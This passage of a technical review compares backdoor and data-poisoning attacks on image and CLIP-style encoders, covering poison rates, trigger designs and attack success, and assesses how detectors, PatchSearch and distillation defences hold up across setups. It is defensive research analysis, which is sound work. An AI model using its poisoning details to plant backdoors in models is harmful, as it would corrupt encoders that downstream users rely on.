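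But the ASR exaggerates the fall. The extra loss shrank only threefold, and in many of the errors the classifier chose another dog breed, of which ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred. Saha and colleagues list Rottweiler last among the five most frequent wrong answers. If their list runs from most to least frequent, the classifier also mistook at least 1,013 pictures for each of the other four breeds, and at least a tenth of the test set for one of the five. Some of those pictures would show other dogs, which such a weak classifier would confuse even without poisoning.

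The second experiment used this spillover deliberately. Saha and colleagues chose ten kinds of cat, from Persian cats to jaguars, and pasted the trigger onto a tenth of the pictures of each, so the poison rate stayed at 0.1%. Five of the ten most frequent wrong answers were cats. Egyptian cat came first with 1,538 pictures, followed by tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561. The test set has 500 pictures of the ten kinds chosen, so at least 2,200 of these 2,707 pictures did not show any of them.

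With the same amount of poison, those three classes attracted nearly three times as many pictures as Rottweiler. But cats may be easier targets, since tabby cat had about three times as many false positives as Rottweiler on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2. Saha and colleagues also give no clean-encoder counts for the cat experiment. That experiment shows that a trigger can become tied to a broad concept, but not that spreading the poison over related classes works better than concentrating it on one.

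Each experiment is a single training run. The gap between 1,013 and 52 is far too large for sampling error, so the poison clearly had an effect among a thousand classes, but the size of that effect is much less certain. If targets vary as much on ImageNet-1k as they did on ImageNet-100, where Rottweiler was an average target for MoCo v2, other classes would score from about 0.4% to 6.5%. Pretraining again could change the result, as it did for Rottweiler when Tejankar and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-100 runs. The ImageNet-1k experiments also leave out BYOL and MSF, the more vulnerable methods in the original tests.

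### Three million captioned pictures

The largest well-documented poisoning experiments use captioned images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked the kind of training that produced CLIP. They trained models from scratch, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned pictures from the web. Their trigger was a 16×16-pixel checkerboard, a tenth of the area of SSLBKD's patch. They placed it on pictures of any kind and paired those pictures with captions related to the target class.

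They trained 32 models at each of three poison levels, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. With 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset, the ASR was 50%. They measured it by matching pictures to sentences, without a linear probe. The other two levels were apparently 150 and 1,500 pictures. (The text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, which would be 15 pictures, but the plot starts at 150.) This attack used a smaller patch than the Rottweiler run and fewer than a quarter as many poisoned pictures, but its ASR was 25 times as high.

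Carlini and Terzis also tested an easier attack, which uses no trigger and aims to get one particular picture misclassified. It succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned examples among three million, and 20% of the time with 15 in a set of 15 million captioned pictures. They conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison. The attack on it succeeded half as often with five times as many poisoned examples, but the difference in success rates could be chance if each figure rests on 32 trials. They ran the backdoor attack only on the smaller dataset.

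The poisoning rates are easy to mix up. In the DEFUSE paper, Chen and colleagues write that poisoning 0.001% of the data is enough for a successful backdoor, apparently referring to Carlini and Terzis. But Carlini and Terzis's backdoor needed 0.01% to reach an attack success rate of 50%, and their 0.0001% figure is for the attack on a single image.

### Why captions make it a different problem

CLIP-style training adjusts an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ together. For a picture $a$ and its caption $b$, it raises the similarity

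$$\langle f(a),\, g(b) \rangle$$

relative to the similarity between $a$ and the other captions in the batch. An attacker who writes the caption therefore decides what the picture's features should move towards. In image-only training, the link between trigger and target class can form only indirectly.

Captions also let an attacker put the trigger on any picture, whereas most image-only attacks are limited by the size of the target class. Carlini and Terzis could therefore poison pictures at random, while Saha and colleagues ran out of Rottweiler pictures to poison.

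The attacker still faces a difficulty that older attacks on supervised learning don't have. Training can raise the similarity by moving the picture's features towards the caption's or the caption's features towards the picture's, and only the first corrupts the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore use many different captions, reasoning that it is easier to change one picture's features than those of every caption.

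A linear probe may also miss a backdoor in a model trained on captioned images. Carlini and Terzis found that the zero-shot classifier, which uses sentences, could be vulnerable when a linear probe on the same encoder was not. Zhang and colleagues' 0% for Rottweilers suggested the same disagreement. In the attack on a single picture, the two classifiers always agreed.

### Does the number of poisoned pictures matter, or the share?

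Carlini and Terzis tested this directly for captioned training, which nobody seems to have done systematically for images alone. To save computation they replaced the ASR with a score for how similar triggered pictures are to one another:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity of triggered pictures} - \text{mean similarity of ordinary pictures}}{\text{standard deviation of the similarity of ordinary pictures}}$$

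In a model trained with 0.01% poison, two triggered pictures had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures, which gives a score of about 5. The printed definition of the score divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation. Each data point in these tests comes from eight trained models.

Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset from 50,000 to three million pictures. With 300 poisoned pictures, the score stayed about the same, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed about the same up to one million pictures, then dropped at two and three million. They conclude that above a threshold number of poisoned pictures, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

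In the Rottweiler comparison, by contrast, the number of poisoned pictures stayed the same and the ASR collapsed. The two results are compatible because the attacks and the measures differ. The score $z$ measures how much triggered pictures resemble one another, not how much they resemble the target class. A trigger that pulled every picture into a single cluster far from the target would get a high $z$ and an ASR near zero. Captions naming the target make that less likely but still possible. The Rottweiler comparison is therefore a better guide to image-only training, even though it rests on a single large run.

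The same paper comes closest in this literature to testing model size alone. Models with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. Models with five million sometimes did, with scores ranging from 0.3 to 5.4. At 30 million, the score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were also more accurate, so size may have helped the attacker by making the models better at learning in general. All of these models were much smaller than ViT-B, which has 86 million parameters.

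Other groups have repeated parts of this work. Besides Zhang and colleagues' test on 500,000 pairs, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) includes the single-picture attack on one million pairs, with a higher success rate than on three million. Both that paper and *CleanCLIP* (2023) propose defences. For *CleanCLIP*, another group trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned pictures.

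### Large encoders that were altered later

Papers on attacks and defences often report a backdoor in CLIP, but in nearly every case the experimenters added it after OpenAI had finished training the model. These results therefore don't show that poisoning a training set of 400 million pictures works.

Jia and colleagues applied BadEncoder to CLIP and to an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, attacked encoders used in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They fine-tuned a pretrained encoder with their own objective until any picture containing the trigger had nearly the same features as one picture they had chosen. They report a success rate above 99%.

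For comparison, Liu and Zhang tried, on CLIP encoders, two attacks that they class as data poisoning. The similarity between triggered pictures and the chosen picture rose only slightly, at most from 0.232 to 0.265. Those attacks target a class rather than one exact picture, so this test puts them at a disadvantage. Still, the results show that an attacker who controls training can reach a precision that poisoned data alone did not.

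In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on five backdoored encoders, among them CLIP with a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-L. Without a defence, the attack success rates were between 83% and 100%. All five encoders came from attacks on already-trained encoders, including BadEncoder, BadCLIP (which was designed for CLIP), and Liu and Zhang's attack.

Liu and Zhang classify BadCLIP as data poisoning, while the DEFUSE paper classifies it as training manipulation. Both labels are understandable if the attacker feeds poisoned pairs to a model that OpenAI has already trained. The question of scale depends on whether the poison was present during the original training.

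### A poisoned DINO on ImageNet-1k

In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose detecting backdoors by checking whether a suspect encoder agrees with trusted ones about what a picture shows. To test this, they report poisoning DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k. This appears to be the only work since the start of 2025 that reports poisoning a DINO-type transformer on ImageNet-1k or a larger dataset.

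The experiments used seven attacks, including SSLBKD, CTRL, CorruptEncoder, BLTO and Noisy Alignment. Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 99.2% and was at least 94.4% for every attack. Clean accuracy was between 73% and 77%. If these figures came from poisoned data alone, they would overturn much of what the smaller experiments suggest. In those, SSLBKD succeeded only 34.5% of the time on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-100, and CTRL's success rate fell to almost nothing when training included blur, as DINO's standard recipe does.

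It is unclear from the setup section whether the group trained the transformer from scratch on poisoned pictures or continued from an already trained encoder. Three details suggest the latter. In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls pretraining. Two of the seven attacks, BadEncoder and the related DRUPE, alter an encoder directly. Seven separate DINO runs on ImageNet-1k would take far more computation than anything else in this field. Until the starting point is clear, the result is weak evidence about data poisoning at scale.

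In their CLIP experiment, the group poisoned a ViT-B/16 using 60,000 captioned pictures. With their defence in place, the model classified ImageNet images with 64% accuracy without any labeled examples. A model can't learn that much from 60,000 pictures, so they must have started from a trained CLIP.

| Encoder | Reported by | How the backdoor got in | Poison in the original training? |
|---|---|---|---|
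| ResNet-18, ImageNet-1k | Saha and colleagues | trigger on about 1,300 pictures | yes |
| ResNet-50, three million captioned pictures | Carlini and Terzis; *CleanCLIP* | up to 1,500 poisoned pictures with captions | yes |
| CLIP, ViT-B | Chen and colleagues, DEFUSE | extra training on 50,000 pairs, 500 of them poisoned | no |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Chen and colleagues, Platonic Defense | extra training on 60,000 pairs | almost certainly not |
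| CLIP; Google's ImageNet encoder | Jia and colleagues | further training with the attacker's objective | no |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 to ViT-L | Huang and colleagues | BadCLIP; Liu and Zhang's attack | no |
| DINO, ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | Chen and colleagues, Platonic Defense | seven attacks | unclear |

### What other groups have rerun

The last table lists the main findings and the largest setting in which each was tested by poisoning the original training. A rerun counts as independent only if the two papers share no authors. Tejankar co-wrote the SSLBKD paper, so the later repeats by Tejankar and colleagues are useful but not independent. None of these experiments trained on as many as a billion images, so any forecast for that scale extrapolates by a factor of nearly 800 from the ImageNet-1k experiments and more than 300 from the backdoor experiments on captioned images.

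| Finding | Largest dataset | Largest encoder | Independently rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD's patch ties triggered pictures to one class | ImageNet-1k, one target | ResNet-18; ViT-B on ImageNet-100 | four groups on smaller datasets, with very different ASRs; none on ImageNet-1k |
| Errors spread to related classes | ImageNet-1k | ResNet-18 | no |
| An MAE resists SSLBKD better than contrastive-style methods do | ImageNet-100 | ViT-B | no |
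| Blur nearly removes CTRL at its default strength | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | yes, by two groups on different datasets |
| CorruptEncoder and BLTO reach ASRs above 95% | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | yes, but the rerun gave 20–78% |
| Noisy Alignment beats earlier attacks | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | no |
| ASR peaks early in training and then falls | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | two groups, with different attacks |
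| A few hundred captioned pictures can plant a backdoor | 3 million pairs | ResNet-50 | yes, on 500,000 pairs, with one target at 0% |
| A few captioned examples can get one chosen picture misclassified | 15 million pairs | ResNet-50 | yes, on 1 million pairs |
| With captions, the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share | 3 million pairs | about 30 million parameters | no |
| With captions, larger encoders are easier to backdoor | 3 million pairs | about 30 million parameters | no |

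## Do conclusions about defences survive a change of setup?

Most conclusions about defences do not survive a change of setup. Researchers test a defence on encoders that they have poisoned themselves, so anything that changes an attack's success can also change how well the defence appears to work. Two detectors that separated poisoned from clean images well on CIFAR-10 did little better than guessing on ImageNet-100. Distillation has been the most reliable defence across setups, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy.

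### Detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

A detector gives each image a suspicion score. Researchers often sum up its quality with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image $x_p$ gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean image $x_c$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_p) > s(x_c)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x_p) = s(x_c)\big)$$

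A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on their own attack and two older attacks. DECREE searches for a small pattern that gives many different images nearly the same features. DeDe trains a network to rebuild images from their features and treats a large error as suspicious.

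| Detector | Attack | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | BadEncoder | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| DECREE | SSLBKD | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DECREE | Noisy Alignment | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| DeDe | BadEncoder | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| DeDe | SSLBKD | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeDe | Noisy Alignment | 0.87 | 0.58 |

An AUC of 0.31 means that the clean image got the higher score in about 69% of pairs. Anyone who knew this could reverse the scores and get a mediocre detector with an AUC of 0.69. But a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and reversed scores would do slightly worse than guessing against the other two attacks.

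The table is better evidence that the detectors don't work on ImageNet-100 than that Noisy Alignment is hard to detect, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret the results of their attack. DeDe lost between 26 and 30 points against each of the three attacks, and it did slightly better on ImageNet-100 against Noisy Alignment than against SSLBKD.

Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results in the DEFUSE paper to image size. DeDe's developers used 64×64 images, and at 224×224 the reconstructed images are so much worse that pixel errors become unreliable. But the CIFAR-10 runs in the Noisy Alignment paper apparently also used ten times the poison rate of the ImageNet-100 runs, so the poison rate could be another cause. Rerunning DeDe on ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64×64 would show how much of the drop in performance comes from resolution.

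SCAn, a detector from supervised learning, looks for a class whose features seem to come from two different groups. It identified the poisoned class every time on CIFAR-10 and never on ImageNet-100.

### PatchSearch needs a strong backdoor

Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch to remove poisoned images from a training set without labels or trusted data. The defender trains an encoder on the suspect images and sorts them into 1,000 clusters by their features. For each image in a sample, PatchSearch finds the patch that contributes most to the image's place in its cluster. It then pastes that patch onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the cluster of the image it came from. A trigger should move many more of them than an ordinary piece of background.

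The program concentrates on the most suspicious clusters, so it has to score only about 6% of the dataset. The 20 highest-scoring patches then serve as examples for a small classifier that scans every training image. The defender deletes the flagged images and trains a new encoder on the rest.

At a poison rate of 0.5%, PatchSearch found 98–99% of SSLBKD's poisoned images, and 48–59% of the images it deleted were poisoned. It deleted at most about 1,600 of 127,000 images, so the false alarms removed little clean data. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7% for a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL and from 34.5% to 0.8% for a ViT-B trained with MoCo v3, close to the clean encoders' 0.5%.

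PatchSearch did not work with a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, where the attack success rate (ASR) was only 14.2%. On average, about half of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned, compared with 99.5% for BYOL. Tejankar and colleagues concluded that the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to detect. They filtered the data with the ViT-B encoder instead and trained the ResNet-18 on what remained, which reduced its ASR to 0.8% but required training a second, much larger encoder.

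The attack had an ASR of 14% on the ResNet-18 with MoCo v2, but it succeeded more than twice as often on the ViT-B, where PatchSearch found nearly all the poisoned images. A group that tested only the ResNet-18 might have decided that it didn't need a defence, and if it had tried PatchSearch anyway, it would have concluded that the method doesn't work. A dataset that looks almost harmless when tested on one encoder can still plant a strong backdoor in another.

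Tejankar and colleagues had the same problem with a defence of their own. i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a random crop of one training image onto another, cut the ASR from 34.5% to 4.9% on the ViT-B and from 42.0% to 7.4% on the ResNet-18 with BYOL. It also raised the clean accuracy of both MoCo versions by about five points. But they had to run PatchSearch on encoders trained without i-CutMix, because the search works by using the backdoor that i-CutMix suppresses.

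The number of images PatchSearch deletes is not a useful sign of poisoning either. It deleted about 6,000 images from a clean dataset, several times as many as from a poisoned one, presumably because its classifier had learned from 20 ordinary patches.

### When another group reruns PatchSearch

PatchSearch did far worse against Noisy Alignment. Chen and colleagues measured a recall of 46% with MoCo v2 and 49% with SimSiam, with a precision of about 1%. In the MoCo v2 run, PatchSearch deleted 38,710 images, nearly a third of the dataset, and only about 300 of them were poisoned. Because it also deleted so many clean images, the poison rate fell only from 0.5% to about 0.4%. The ASR fell from 84.8% to 61.0% with MoCo v2 and from 97.1% to 77.1% with SimSiam.

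A weak backdoor can't explain these failures. The attack may cause them by keeping the trigger separate from the target-class content. The search settings may also matter, since Tejankar and colleagues found that the search works best when its patch is about the size of the trigger. They suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one whose scores vary most relative to their mean. Running the same code on SSLBKD's images with BYOL, where the original recall was 98%, would help show whether the attack or the rerun was responsible.

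Leaving out part of a defence when rerunning it can greatly change the result. In the DEFUSE paper, Chen and colleagues report that PatchSearch found only 23.1% of SSLBKD's poisoned images, but 98.3% once they added a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images. Tejankar and colleagues' original PatchSearch already includes a classifier, which needs no trusted images. A reader who saw only the 23.1% would think that PatchSearch fails against the attack it was designed to stop.

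### Distillation removes the backdoor and some of the accuracy

Saha and colleagues proposed a defence for someone who has a poisoned encoder and a smaller set of clean, unlabeled images. The defender trains a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on the clean images only. Because the new encoder is never trained on triggered images, it is unlikely to learn the poisoned encoder's response to the trigger.

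The student copies similarities between images, not the features themselves. For an image $x$ and a set of random reference images with teacher features $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the program turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x), a_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x), a_j)/\tau)}$$

It computes these for the teacher and the student and trains the student to reduce the difference between the two distributions. Saha and colleagues tried this on MoCo v2 encoders trained on ImageNet-100 with a poison rate of 1%.

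| Encoder | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, triggered images | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 49.9% | 47.0% | 23 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
| Distilled on 25% of the images | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distilled on 10% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distilled on 5% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |

Distillation with 25% of the images, about 32,000, removed nearly all the false positives and lowered clean accuracy by about five points. With 5%, the false positives stayed low, so the attacker could rarely choose the predicted class, but the student classified triggered images less accurately than the undefended encoder did.

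Distillation also worked against Noisy Alignment. Chen and colleagues used it to bring the ASR below 1%, but again lost much of the clean accuracy. This makes it the best-supported defence here, although both tests used patch triggers on ImageNet-100. A fair test of its value would compare the student with an encoder trained from scratch on the same clean images, because a defender who has those images could ignore the poisoned data.

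### The attacks that 2026 defence papers choose

Recent defence papers mostly test against backdoors that already work very well. Chen and colleagues' DEFUSE paper pairs each of seven attacks with a single encoder. DEFUSE reconstructs images with a pretrained generator and compares the results with the originals using DINOv2. The last column gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Guessing scores about 0.5 if half the test images contain the trigger, as they appear to here.

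| Attack | Encoder | ASR | AUPRC of DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | ResNet-18 | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| CTRL | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 63.6% | 0.84 |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 84.1% | 0.89 |
| BLTO | ResNet-18 | 87.2% | 0.88 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 88.9% | 0.90 |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.2% | 0.96 |
| DRUPE | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 0.81 |

Apart from DRUPE, an attack designed to evade detectors, DEFUSE detects attacks with higher success rates better, and the two rankings match almost exactly. A stronger backdoor probably moves the features of triggered images further from what the images show, which makes the mismatch easier to find. The encoders and types of attack differ from row to row, so this pattern is only suggestive. If it is real, DEFUSE would score lower against SSLBKD at the 5% to 29% success rates that most groups have measured.

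The share of triggered images in the test matters too. For a poisoned share $r$, a recall $R$ and a false alarm rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rR}{rR + (1-r)F}$$

Against SSLBKD, DEFUSE had a recall of 85.2% and a precision of 81.0%. If half the images were triggered, its false alarm rate was about 20%, and at the same threshold its precision would be about 4% in a dataset with 1% poison. PatchSearch's original precision of about 59% is a much better result, because it came from a dataset with only 0.5% poison, where its false alarm rate was about 0.4%.

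Chen and colleagues also tested a dataset with 1% poison, letting each defence delete up to 10% of the images. Almost all the defences failed, and DEFUSE and one other detector succeeded only against Carlini and Terzis's attack on captioned images. This is probably because that attack puts the trigger on images of any subject, so the poisoned images have features that don't match their content. SSLBKD, CTRL and BLTO put the trigger on images of the target class, where features and content agree. DEFUSE can therefore catch a triggered image of another class at test time and still miss the poisoned training images that caused the backdoor.

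A defence can also lower the ASR without restoring normal accuracy. When Chen and colleagues used DEFUSE to repair triggered images for CLIP, the ASR of Carlini and Terzis's attack fell from 95.2% to 8.0%, but accuracy on those images rose only to 22.0%, compared with 62.9% on ordinary images.

In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues use two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, to correct the features of each test image. Against near-perfect backdoors in their DINO encoders, this cut the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Huang and colleagues also tested BackdoorIDS only on strong backdoors, so these tests don't show how either defence performs against a backdoor that works a tenth or a third of the time.

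How well the Platonic defence works also depends on which trusted encoders an attacker can fool. In a version with four of them, an attack that also fooled SigLIP2 succeeded 25.7% of the time, while an attack that fooled any one of the other three instead never succeeded.

### The missing clean-encoder baseline

Neither the DEFUSE paper nor *The Platonic Defense* reports in its main text how often the triggers fool a clean encoder. This matters most for BLTO, whose trigger can work without the poison. Chen and colleagues give BLTO an attack success rate of 87.2% on a ResNet-18 trained with SimSiam on ImageNet-100, while the Noisy Alignment paper gives 31.6% for the same combination. The two experiments may have used different target classes and trained trigger generators. Without the clean encoder's rate, a reader can't tell how much of the 87.2% comes from the poison.

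A defence that compares an image's features with its content should react to BLTO's triggers whether or not anyone poisoned the encoder. The Platonic defence also helped against ordinary adversarial attacks, which alter an image to fool an encoder and need no poisoned training data. Such a defence is useful to whoever runs the encoder, but catching BLTO's triggers isn't by itself evidence that it has detected a backdoor.

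Tejankar and colleagues did report the baseline, and one of their tests shows why defence papers should include it. On CIFAR-10 with BYOL, PatchSearch cut SSLBKD's ASR from 61.9% to 8.2%. A clean encoder scored 7.4% with the same trigger, and without that figure readers could mistake the 8.2% for a sign that the backdoor partly survived.
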